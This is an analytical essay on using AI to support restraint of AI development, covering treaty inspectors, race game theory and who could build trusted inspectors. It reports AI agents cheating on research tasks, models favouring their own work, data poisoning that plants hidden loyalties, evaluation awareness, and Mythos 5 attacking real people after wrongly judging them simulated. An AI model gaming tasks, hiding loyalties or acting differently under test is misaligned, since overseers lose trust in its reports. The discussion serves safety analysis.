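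Whether the methods work on other tasks and models matters more. The agents developed them on chat data, and the researchers then tested the two best on mathematics and coding. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The runner-up recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made coding performance worse. The researchers also applied one leading method to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems, but it improved the score by only half a point, which could have been chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that they didn't draw out the larger model's abilities well enough, but they also think the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they worked with.

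The agents also cheated. On the mathematics problems, one found that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the strong model choose that answer every time. Another, which had to predict whether pieces of code were correct, ran the code and read off the results. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries. Limiting submissions prevented such tricks only when the limit was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

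Claude Opus 4.6 could therefore already do some alignment research in April, and Anthropic has since released stronger models. But Anthropic chose this problem because it has a single objective score, which most alignment problems lack. In a later experiment, Anthropic had Claude train models to do better on public tests of alignment failures, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. These failures are closer to what developers worry about, but the tests still provide scores. Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research in general "enormously challenging".

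### Why alignment research is hard to judge

Carlsmith's essay on automating alignment research explains why a score helps so much. If people can tell whether an AI has done a task well, they can train it on their judgements and correct its mistakes. If they can't, the AI may learn to win approval by cheating or flattery. They may also not know what to make of its work, a problem Carlsmith calls "cluelessness".

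In much alignment research, as in ordinary science, researchers make a prediction, run an experiment and let others repeat it. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating this empirical work because people have a good record of judging science. He expects more trouble with what he calls conceptual research, such as an argument that an AI which behaves well while people can shut it down will still behave well when they can't. Nobody can safely try this at full scale, so reviewers have to rely largely on thinking about the argument, which Carlsmith considers a weak test.

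Experts disagree about which existing alignment research is good. When they read a colleague's work, they can also consider how it was produced, and they usually have good reason to believe the colleague was trying to get the right answer. Such evidence may be harder to get about an AI, which might be aiming for a good review instead. A scheming AI could also sabotage the research or withhold its best ideas.

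Asking AI to review the work doesn't remove the problem, since the models in Epoch's test preferred their own output to better human work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) found early evidence that the models could not yet automate AI research, which suggests that AI has not reached threshold F. Epoch AI's subtitle for the newsletter version, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", suggests that the models may also exaggerate how much they can do.

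Carlsmith takes some comfort that AI capabilities research has similar evaluation problems, which could slow its automation too. He also expects automated empirical research to help with the rest by finding better ways to check an AI's work and detect scheming. A could therefore fall as evaluation methods improve, even if the models stay the same.

There are good reasons to think that fully automating alignment research takes more capability than most inspection does. Inspection is easier to judge because it usually has a definite answer, and testers can use cases where they already know that answer. Conceptual alignment research has no known answers to test against. Alignment is also a young field with few examples of excellent work to train on, whereas an AI inspector could learn from decades of audits and fraud cases.

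It is less certain whether anyone will use that advantage. Carlsmith points out that AI is generally much better at tasks that developers have worked hard to make it good at, and the market may not reward work on inspection. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark of 206 tasks in the fields they consider most valuable for frontier AI. These fields include alignment and self-improving AI, but deliberately exclude government. Models could pass S in general ability long before anyone turns one into a working inspector.

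### Restraint as a political problem

Even if restraint tasks need less capability than alignment research, AI labour may do less for restraint, because restraint is what Carlsmith calls "an especially political problem". An AI may be capable enough to do a restraint task well and still achieve little by doing it.

A laboratory that wants more alignment experiments can run more agents, as Anthropic did, but a government that wants a treaty has to persuade its rival, its own military and perhaps a legislature. Adding a thousand AI negotiators won't make any of them decide a thousand times faster. Even very good inspectors can't inspect a country whose president refuses to admit them.

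Carlsmith regards widespread political will as the first and most important bottleneck. People have managed enormous efforts without AI when they had enough political will. He cites an example from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares: the Allies in the Second World War mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about six trillion dollars in today's money. He expects political will to grow as AI affects more people's lives and evidence of the danger accumulates.

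AI could still influence the politics indirectly. Carlsmith observes that people are less likely to set up an agreement if they can foresee that it will fail. A leader who would accept a pause but doubts that anyone can detect cheating might agree to one if a trusted inspector were available. This problem is partly technical, and AI labour can help with it. A leader who thinks the danger is imaginary would instead need evidence that it is real.

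Alignment research may be the better source of evidence that restraint is needed. Carlsmith notes that even partly automated alignment research could help show that alignment is too hard to solve quickly, and so motivate restraint. An experiment in which a model deceives its developers might persuade a government more than a better treaty draft would. In that case, some of the AI labour most useful for restraint would be alignment research.

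An AI could also win support for restraint by manipulating people. An AI that could manipulate whole governments would have much of what it needs to disempower humanity, so using AI this way would bring S close to D.

### What follows from each ordering

Monitoring and advice that people can check probably require less AI capability than doing all of alignment research, though perhaps not less than doing part of it. Giving a confidential verdict on a hostile state could require as much capability as alignment research, or more. What a restraint plan can achieve depends on which of these tasks it needs AI for.

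If S is below A, an agreement can use an AI inspector while banning AI that could take over alignment research. Governments could start such an agreement earlier, but would leave most of the alignment research to people. A capability limit above A would avoid this, and the inspector would still be well within the limit.

If restraint tasks need less capability than alignment research, that would also help answer the objection that an AI inspector might seize power. Carlsmith expects that any AI able to escape human control and cause a catastrophe could also do alignment research as well as the top human experts. If so, an inspector that couldn't do research at that level couldn't escape and cause a catastrophe either. This reasoning fails if an AI is a poor researcher but an excellent hacker.

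If S equals A, the same AI can do either job, and any time it spends on restraint is taken from alignment research. Suppose that progress in alignment is proportional to AI labour multiplied by time. Moving a share *x* of the labour to restraint then increases total alignment progress only if it lengthens the available time by a fraction greater than *x*/(1 − *x*). Moving 10% of the labour, for example, would have to extend an 18-month pause by more than two months. This could be an excellent use of the labour if the agreement would otherwise collapse for lack of verification, but it would be a poor one if the real obstacle were a leader who didn't want a deal.

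If S is above A, AI can take over alignment research before it can support restraint. The parties would have to begin a pause with human inspectors and existing instruments. During the pause, they could have AI work out how to make a stronger AI inspector trustworthy, but developers would still have to push the frontier past A to build it. If F is also below S, the lateness objection applies too.

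## Whether building these systems speeds up the race

Premise 3 of the bootstrapping problem holds that building a restraint-support system speeds up the race, provokes it, or produces something dangerous in itself. A project would speed up the race most directly if it advanced the frontier to build an inspector. More generally, the effect on speed depends on what a project has to build and how other developers react, while the danger of the system itself depends largely on who controls it.

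### How a restraint project could speed up AI

The most obvious way that building these systems could speed up the race is by producing a stronger general model. A model trained to audit an AI laboratory could probably also write code, run experiments and help build its successor. Even if its developer promised to use it only for inspections, the developer would own a better model than its competitors had and be under pressure to sell it.

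A project that doesn't train such a model may still develop techniques that spread. An AI inspector has to read millions of records without losing track of its task, and software that helps it do so would also help an AI agent carry out a long research project. Developers take this kind of spillover seriously, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed.

A successful tool could also attract investment to AI, but this effect is probably tiny. Axios reported in July 2026 that roughly 40% of the stock market was already tied to expectations about AI, and a treaty-monitoring tool would hardly add to that.

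Rivals' fear could matter much more, because outsiders can't tell whether a large secret training run will produce an inspection system or a weapon. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI research scientist cited by Axios, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

Finally, a developer can disguise ordinary capabilities work as preparation for a slowdown. Anthropic promised in June 2026 to help build the systems for a credible pause, but according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) it gave no specifics. Even a sincere promise of this kind can give a company a respectable reason to keep training.

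Some of these routes close if a project adapts a model that already exists.

| Route | Adapting an existing model | Training a new model for the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger general model | Mostly closed | Open, and probably the largest effect |
| Techniques that spread | Partly open, mainly through software for AI agents | Open, and includes training methods |
| Investment and hype | Very small | Small, unless the model is also a commercial success |
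| Rivals' fear | Open if the project is secret or the tool could spy | Open, since the project resembles an attempt to win |
| Cover for racing | Harder to use, since little new training is needed | Easy to use |

Adapting a model differs from training one in degree. Developers can adapt a model with so much reinforcement learning that it becomes more capable at everything. They could check for this by comparing the adapted model with the original on general tests of coding and research. If its scores have risen sharply, the project has advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, whatever its purpose.

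Existing models already do the basic work of mediation, arbitration and most monitoring, so a project does not need to train a stronger one for these uses. A stronger model might still be needed for an inspector that has to run its own AI experiments, or for AI that would sabotage a frontier laboratory, and training one could speed up the race.

### Peripheral tools and central ones

Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) addresses the worry that speeding up any AI application brings transformative AI closer. It regards some applications, such as automated negotiation tools, as peripheral to core AI progress. They can affect its pace only by attracting investment, which speeds it up, or by drawing talented people away from other AI work, which slows it down. Forethought expects the net effect to be very small and thinks the other consequences of a well-chosen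 tool will very likely matter more.

Other applications could have a larger effect, because automating research in one field may help automate it in another. Forethought would weigh the benefit of having these applications earlier against the preparation the world loses when AI as a whole arrives sooner. It adds that the world will lose more by forgoing useful applications as AI comes to drive more of what matters.

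The argument that these systems are peripheral to AI research is convincing for negotiation, and probably for searching records. It is less convincing for designing verification hardware, since an AI that becomes good at designing tamper-proof chips may also become good at designing faster ones. It does not hold for an inspector that retrains and tests other models, because that work is very close to AI research.

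Forethought also points out that the market may provide a tool anyway, perhaps a year or two later than a dedicated project would. In that case the project does less good than its founders hope, but it also speeds up AI less. Forethought therefore favours applications that the market neglects. Treaty verification is a good candidate because it has few paying customers.

### Carlsmith's list of worries

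In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith addresses the worry that using AI for safety would accelerate AI progress. He argues that people can concentrate on using capable AI once it exists, without trying to make it arrive sooner. He thinks speeding up a safety application will often be worthwhile if it overlaps little with capabilities research. He also expects safety projects to contribute little to AI progress compared with the enormous sums companies already spend on it.

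A rough calculation supports that last point. If dangerous AI were three years away, a project that sped up the whole field by 1% would bring it about 11 days closer. Bringing it a month closer would require a speedup of nearly 3%. A non-profit that adapts an existing model is unlikely to have that much effect, but a frontier laboratory might, because its own research is a large part of the spending Carlsmith has in mind.

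Carlsmith accepts that developers could use the idea of AI for safety as cover. He replies that people should judge the idea on its merits and find other ways to limit its misuse. This is reasonable, but it leaves open how to limit the misuse. A developer could, for example, publish in advance how much compute a restraint project will use, and let outsiders check that the compute went to that project.

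Another worry is that people might build a tool at great expense when a slightly better model would soon have made the work easy. Carlsmith agrees that this is a risk. Forethought suggests investing in things that remain useful as models change, such as high-quality datasets, instead of software built around one model. For inspection, that would mean collecting realistic records with planted violations to test every later model with.

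Carlsmith also considers distraction, complacency and harmful delegation. People may do too little because they expect AI to solve the problem, or rely on AI so much that they understand the world less well. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes a related danger, in which alignment work gives people a false sense of security and they neglect other precautions. An AI inspector that misses most violations could give the parties to a treaty the same false sense of security.

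Distraction may be the most serious of these for efforts to restrain AI development. Human inspectors could already verify a short pause if governments admitted them, but a government that does not want to pause could say that it is waiting for AI inspectors. Carlsmith replies that AI for safety deserves a substantial share of people's effort and so is not a distraction. That may be true of researchers' time, but it does not answer the concern about a government that wants an excuse to delay.

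### A break-even calculation

Suppose that a restraint project would bring dangerous AI one month closer, but has some chance *p* of winning a 24-month slowdown. The expected gain is 24*p* months and the cost is one month, so the project breaks even when

24*p* = 1, or *p* = 1/24 ≈ 4.2%.

By this measure, a project can be worthwhile even if it will probably fail. But the calculation leaves out several factors, some of which change the answer a great deal.

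*p* is how much the project raises the chance that governments agree to the slowdown. If that chance would be 20% without the project and 22% with it, *p* is only 2%, and the project loses time on average.

A project can also make a deal by other means less likely by frightening a rival. If it cut that chance by five percentage points, another 1.2 months would be lost, bringing the total loss to 2.2 months and raising the break-even chance of success to about 9%. The losses from separate projects also add up. If ten developers each brought dangerous AI a month closer while building their own inspectors, they would need a combined chance of success of about 42% to break even. This is a good argument for sharing one project.

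Some months are also worth more than others. Carlsmith observes that a pause is especially useful once AI can greatly help with safety, because researchers can then use it for that work. If each month of the slowdown were worth three months now, the break-even point would fall to about 1.4%. But chips and ideas may accumulate during a slowdown and let developers advance unusually fast when it ends. If this cancelled half of the time gained, the break-even point would double to about 8%.

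The calculation therefore favours cheap projects that adapt existing models and that other countries can observe. For a project that trains a new frontier model in secret, one month is probably far too low an estimate of the harm, most of which would come from how rivals respond.

### The race as a game

Carlsmith's model of two countries puts the risk of extinction at 50% if a government builds first, 60% if its rival does and 10% if both wait. The model can also show how confident a government must be that its rival will wait before it should wait too. The calculation here adds four assumptions to Carlsmith's figures: the government values survival at 1 if it leads, 0.2 if its rival leads and 0.7 if both wait, and each side wins half of all races.

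Multiplying the chance of survival by its value gives the government's expected payoff in each case.

| | Rival waits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Government waits | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 |
| Government races | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | ½ × 0.50 + ½ × 0.08 = 0.29 |

If the rival waits, waiting is better by 0.13. If the rival races, racing is better by 0.21. The government does not know which its rival will do, so let *q* be its confidence that the rival will wait. Its expected payoffs are then:

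- from waiting, 0.63*q* + 0.08(1 − *q*) = 0.08 + 0.55*q*
- from racing, 0.50*q* + 0.29(1 − *q*) = 0.29 + 0.21*q*

Waiting is better when 0.08 + 0.55*q* is greater than 0.29 + 0.21*q*, where *q* is the probability that the rival waits. This is true when *q* is above about 62%. A government that considers its rival slightly more likely than not to wait should therefore still race, even though both sides would be much better off if both waited.

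The 62% figure depends heavily on how well the two countries would share the future. If the government valued the shared world at 0.9 instead of 0.7, it would need only about 40% confidence. At 0.6, it would need 84%. Credible promises to share the benefits of AI can therefore reduce the pressure to race, even if neither side learns anything new about what the other is doing.

The provocation complaint fits this model. Suppose a rival is 70% confident that the government will wait, and the government then starts a huge training run to build an inspector. If the rival's confidence falls to 55%, its best choice changes from waiting to racing, even though the government may not have been trying to win. The same thing can happen if officials keep predicting that the other side will cheat, and Carlsmith warns that such predictions can be self-fulfilling.

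### How verification can calm a race

Verification gives each government better reason to believe that the other is waiting. It also makes waiting less damaging when that belief is wrong, because a government that discovers cheating early can start racing before it is too late.

Suppose that inspections catch half of all cheating early enough for the government to rejoin the race on equal terms. When its rival cheats, the government gets 0.29 half the time and 0.08 the other half, for an average of 0.185. Waiting is then worthwhile if the government is at least about 45% confident that its rival won't cheat, instead of 62%. If inspections catch 90% of cheating in time, the threshold falls to about 14%.

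The inspector does not have to use force or shut anything down, and both governments remain free to race. It does not have to be perfect either, which is a point against premise 2, because an AI that misses half of all violations could still change a government's decision. Speed matters more, because an inspector that finds the violation after the rival has gained a decisive lead is little better than no inspector.

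Companies can use the same principle without building anything. OpenAI and Anthropic published pretraining figures, which Kaplan notes laboratories rarely share. These figures make it a little easier for each company to tell whether it is alone in holding back.

Verification will not persuade a government to wait if that government thinks there is no chance of extinction. Its payoffs are then the values it places on each outcome. When its rival waits, it gets 1 by racing and 0.7 by waiting. When its rival races, it gets 0.6 by racing and 0.2 by waiting. It therefore races in both cases, and proof that its rival is waiting only assures it of an easy win.

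A government with these payoffs might still sign an agreement, since it gets 0.7 if both sides wait and 0.6 if both race, but it would cheat whenever it could. A government that cares more about getting AI's benefits quickly might not sign at all. The inspector would then show the cautious side that its rival is racing, which gives it a reason to race too.

This can happen even if a government accepts that there is some risk. Suppose it believes racing alone carries a risk *r*, and that mutual waiting cuts the risk to a fifth of that, as in Carlsmith's figures. If its rival waits, the government does better by waiting too only when 0.7(1 − *r*/5) is greater than 1 − *r*, which requires *r* to be above about 35%. A government that puts the risk at 20% would race even if it were certain that its rival would not. To choose waiting, it would need either better evidence of the danger or a penalty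 large enough to make cheating unattractive.

### Racing for a lead to impose restraint

Some strategists would use a lead in AI to bring rivals into an agreement. Carlsmith discusses the "entente" strategy that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in 2024. A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, scale up quickly and deny its adversaries chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use military superiority to pressure other countries, and offer them a share of AI's benefits, until they joined. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar proposal that year. He suggested that the United States offer China a deal once it was clear that America would win.

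In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei restated his plan for a coalition whose members would share chips with one another and withhold them from outsiders. They would try to make membership so attractive that, ideally, the whole world would eventually join. Amodei's aims went beyond safety, but Carlsmith notes that such a coalition could also enforce restraint.

The race game shows why this might work. Suppose that one side is far enough ahead to win 90% of races. For the side behind, a mutual race is worth 0.1 × 0.50 + 0.9 × 0.08, or about 0.12, and waiting while the leader races is worth 0.08, so it has little to lose by accepting restraint. But the lead also makes the leader less willing to wait, because a mutual race is now worth about 0.46 to it instead of 0.29. It should wait only if it is at least about 74% confident that its rival will too.

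How much the coalition speeds up the race also depends on how it gets its lead. Export controls can slow the other side without advancing the frontier, while scaling up quickly brings dangerous AI closer for everyone. Amodei considers export controls a major reason for the American lead. The entente uses both methods, so a version that only withheld chips would avoid much of the acceleration, though not the hostility.

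That hostility could be severe. Amodei compares a country with powerful AI and a rival three years behind to Second World War marines and medieval swordsmen. A Chinese official who believed this would have good reason to race harder, or to sabotage the leader before the gap grew that wide. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how large a lead it needs, in which abilities and for how long. He also asks why anyone should assume the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make every other source of national strength irrelevant.

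Rivals can also doubt the motives of people who propose restraint. An analysis from Fudan University, in Shanghai, treats Anthropic's June proposal for a pause as part of a wider strategy that includes defence work, cybersecurity and lobbying. A coalition that openly seeks military superiority would find it even harder to persuade China that an inspection system had no other purpose. Carlsmith's main concern is that restraint imposed through military dominance would concentrate power dangerously.

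The entente is easiest to defend when the trailing government denies the risk, because verification alone cannot restrain such a government. But if both governments take the danger seriously, the entente may destroy the trust that would have let them stop.

### Racing for a lead to afford restraint

A developer can also seek a lead so that it can later slow down without falling behind. This has the advantage of requiring nobody else's consent, but gaining the lead can bring dangerous AI closer by more time than the later slowdown restores. Suppose that a laboratory's efforts bring dangerous AI six months closer and leave the laboratory four months ahead of its nearest competitor. If it uses the whole lead for safety work, dangerous AI still arrives two months earlier than it otherwise would have.

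The exchange could be worthwhile if the four months came when AI could do a great deal of safety research. It would be a bad one if competitors responded by speeding up, since the lead might then disappear. Carlsmith adds that people are right to be sceptical of developers who race to the brink and promise to stop at the last moment. These developers might stop too late or not at all, and racing itself creates momentum.

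Amodei (2026) gives the best safety argument for leading the race in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that a successful and careful company can start a "Race to the Top", in which others copy its safety methods to compete for staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in a practice after a few recruits mention it. He denies that the aim is to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

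Amodei admits that being ahead gives a company more influence over the others but also accelerates the field. He argues that Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, and says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead.

Other evidence from 2026 is mixed. Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. One executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) reports that when the company called for a coordinated pause in June, it again warned that rivals would race ahead if one company stopped alone. A lead over competitors was supposed to prevent that situation.

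In September, Amodei (2026) called on the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to slow how fast models improve. Karpf (2026) objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company asking for a slowdown was winning the race and preparing to go public. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR's researchers attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI.

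Anthropic then gave up some of its lead. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on advancing the frontier to other projects, including alignment. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay.

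A six-week delay matters to a company in close competition, but it is small compared with the acceleration. Anthropic delayed only pretraining, but even if it had stopped all progress for six weeks of a year in which it was working twice as fast, it would still have made about 1.8 years' progress at the old pace.

There is better evidence that a leading company can influence what others say and publish. Parekh (2026) recounts in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's September proposal on the day it appeared, though Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had spoken against a slowdown two days earlier. Fortune (2026) had already noted that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be competing to look more careful, while trying not to slow down so much that customers left. This kind of competition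 can spread safety practices that cost little, but it is much less likely to produce a long pause, because the company that pauses longest loses the most customers.

Amodei now wants laws covering every frontier developer, including limits on how fast AI can improve itself. He still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. The safer course for a laboratory that wants to support restraint is to adapt its existing models and let competitors see what it is doing. If it trained a more powerful model for this purpose, its rivals would have to trust it to stop once it got ahead, and the longest pause it can cite so far is a few weeks.

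## Who could be trusted to build and run these systems

A laboratory that adapts an existing model in full view of its competitors may avoid provoking them, but they still have to trust the finished system's reports. Their trust depends on whether the model favours anyone, whether its builder intended it to, and what the people in charge of it can do with the power it gives them. An honest builder can unintentionally produce a biased model, and even a model that reports honestly can be used by a dishonest government.

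### Hidden loyalties in the model

A model has a hidden loyalty if it tends to favour one party in a way that does not show in ordinary use. An AI inspector with a hidden loyalty might report violations accurately everywhere except in its maker's home country. The company's leaders could train this loyalty into the model, perhaps on a government's orders, and so could a single employee or an intruder who gained access to the training data.

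A bias can also arise by accident. Developers often train one model on the output of another, and the new model can pick up the other's traits even when that output is unrelated to them. An AI inspector trained on the output of its developer's commercial model might therefore inherit a preference for that company.

Some inspectors would also have to judge AI systems, for example by checking whether the AI agents in a laboratory had started training runs without permission. An inspector built on a closely related model might share those agents' aims or blind spots. The models that Epoch AI tested preferred their own output to better work by people. This bias is mild and does not prove that a model would cover up a violation, but it is a reason to choose an inspector from a different model family from the agents it inspects.

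Ordinary testing is a poor way to find a hidden loyalty, because the loyalty may affect very few cases. If it affected one record in a million, a test on 10,000 randomly chosen records would have only about a 1% chance of including an affected one.

Auditors could also examine the training data, but Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that checking it one batch at a time can fail. They told a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists never answered in German. When they mixed the lists with 100,000 ordinary ones written for other users, a copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never if it did not.

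They propose that the ordinary lists provide a contrast. In the original 5,000 examples, the name and the number task always occur together, so the model cannot learn which of them goes with German. It tends to associate German with the task. The ordinary lists contain the same task without any link to German, which leaves the name as the only explanation.

The effect also occurred with a harmful trait. The researchers trained the model on examples of cheating, each paired with an instruction to cheat. Adding clean examples raised the rate of misaligned answers under that instruction from 6.7% to 15.7%, while the rate under an ordinary instruction stayed about the same as before training.

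Auditors who checked each batch of an AI inspector's training data separately could approve every batch and still end up with a disloyal inspector. They would need to see the whole training set as the developer used it, and then test the finished model. This matters especially for a joint project, in which each government might supply half the data and check only the other's half.

Clarke and colleagues tested only two small language models and a simple image classifier, used data they had poisoned themselves, and did not test pretraining. They also found that the effect disappeared when they removed the names from every example. Developers might therefore make an inspector safer by deleting the names of companies and countries from its training data and from the records it inspects. The inspector could still guess the country from the language or the type of chip, so this would reduce the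 danger but not remove it.

### Certifying a model that suspects a test

Governments would want to certify an AI inspector through tests before relying on it, but a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in a real inspection. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests frontier models before release. In one of its tests, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

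Suppose that an AI inspector being certified finds all of 1,000 planted violations. Certifiers could then be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 0.3% of violations like these. But if it suspected a test in 96% of the trials, only the other 40 would show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. From 40 successes, certifiers could be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than about 7% of violations when it doesn't suspect a test. This assumes that the model's written reasoning shows when it is suspicious, and that a treaty inspector would be suspicious as often as Mythos 5.2 was in a quite different kind of test.

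A model's suspicion that it is being tested may do no harm, because a good human auditor also wonders whether a document was planted. The important question is how much the suspicion changes what the model does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity linked an awareness of being tested to an actual choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A government deciding whether to accept an inspector would need that estimate.

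The parties could partly solve this problem by continuing the tests for as long as the agreement lasted. If they kept planting violations among the real records, an inspector would always have good reason to think that a violation might be a test, and so to report it. Shops do something similar when they send anonymous customers to check on their staff.

A model may also wrongly decide that something real is only a test. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations that recreated the situation. In these, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm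 real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

An inspector that made this mistake might dismiss a real violation as part of an exercise. The parties could not rule that out by asking the model what it would do, since Mythos 5 answered a direct question correctly and then acted against its answer. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model seems to think the situation isn't real.

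Reading an AI inspector's reasoning would help certifiers less than they might hope. A common way to supervise an AI agent is to have another AI review its actions and written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. Certification can therefore lower the chance that an inspector is disloyal, but for now it cannot give two hostile governments much assurance. They will also want to know who built the model.

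### Comparing the possible builders

The candidates differ in what they know, what they stand to gain, and whether a rival state would accept their work.

| Builder | Expertise | Conflict of interest | Access to compute | Acceptability to a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier company | Highest | Severe, since it would be inspecting itself or its competitors | Ample | Low |
| One government | Moderate without company staff | Severe, since it is a party to the agreement | Ample if it can pay or compel companies | Very low |
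| Two rivals jointly | High if both send good people | Strong on each side, but in opposite directions | Ample | Highest, despite fear of leaks |
| International agency | Low at first | Divided loyalties among staff and members | Whatever members provide | Moderate |
| Independent body | High in testing, lower in training | Smaller, but it needs companies' cooperation | Little | Depends on its home country and funders |

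Frontier companies know most about how a developer might hide a training run, but they would benefit from an inspector that overlooked their own runs. Outsiders would have to rely partly on employees to report problems. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a case that may make employees more cautious. On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

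The three researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how they had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Public evidence does not show who is right. But a foreign government considering whether to trust an inspector built by a company would notice that the company decides what its safety staff may tell outsiders.

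Several companies could build an inspector together so that none of them controlled it, but they might face legal trouble. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies in September, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had already asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

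The suit is only an allegation, and public support for a slowdown is very different from a secret deal, but the subscribers' general worry is reasonable. Forethought lists collusion between AI companies against the rest of society among the possible harms of coordination technology. A shared inspector that kept the companies' secrets from everyone else could also hide an agreement on prices. Companies that build such an inspector together would therefore need to involve a regulator or some other outsider.

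A government could supply that oversight at home, but its rivals would distrust any inspector it controlled. Recent American policy gives them good reason. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) examines a June executive order that called for a voluntary framework under which the government would see top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice.

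These events show that a government can stop a leading company within days, which is encouraging for domestic restraint. But they also make it less likely that China would accept an inspector from an American company, because a government that can make a company withdraw a model can probably also make it alter one. American officials would have at least as much reason to suspect an inspector from a Chinese company.

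If two rivals like the United States and China built the system together, each would have a reason to look for the other's tricks, including a hidden loyalty to the other's government. Neither would need to trust the other's intentions, as long as both could examine all the training data and the finished model. They could avoid revealing their best methods by starting from an already published model. The main weakness is that both might overlook a loyalty to a third party, such as the company that trained the published model.

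Governments have not come close to a joint project of this kind. After a summit in September 2026, Axios reported that the United States had announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China, in its account, called for AI to remain under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks included this. The two governments could use their dialogue to propose a shared inspector, but they have not yet put even their simpler promises in writing.

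An international agency would spread control more widely. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes one that would promote research, share the benefits of AI and monitor compliance with safety rules. It would grow out of the existing network of national AI safety institutes, starting with joint model evaluations and later trying out data centre inspections. Under a companion agreement, countries without certified regulation could not import advanced chips. This would give governments a reason to join, though a weaker one for countries that make their own chips.

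The agency's greatest handicap is time, since Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build. Compute is a smaller problem because the agency could adapt an existing model, which would take only a small fraction of the chips and power needed for a frontier training run. The proposal estimates that a frontier run in 2030 could need tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips and five gigawatts of power, which no agency is likely to have.

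Belfield also suggests that the United States and its allies train frontier AI in a joint public-private project, and argues that this could be more legitimate, more secure and less open to misuse than a project run by one company or one state. But if the joint project supplied inspectors for China, it would have much the same problem as an American project. Agreements with adversaries come last in the plan's five phases, so a rival would be asked to accept a system its opponents had already finished.

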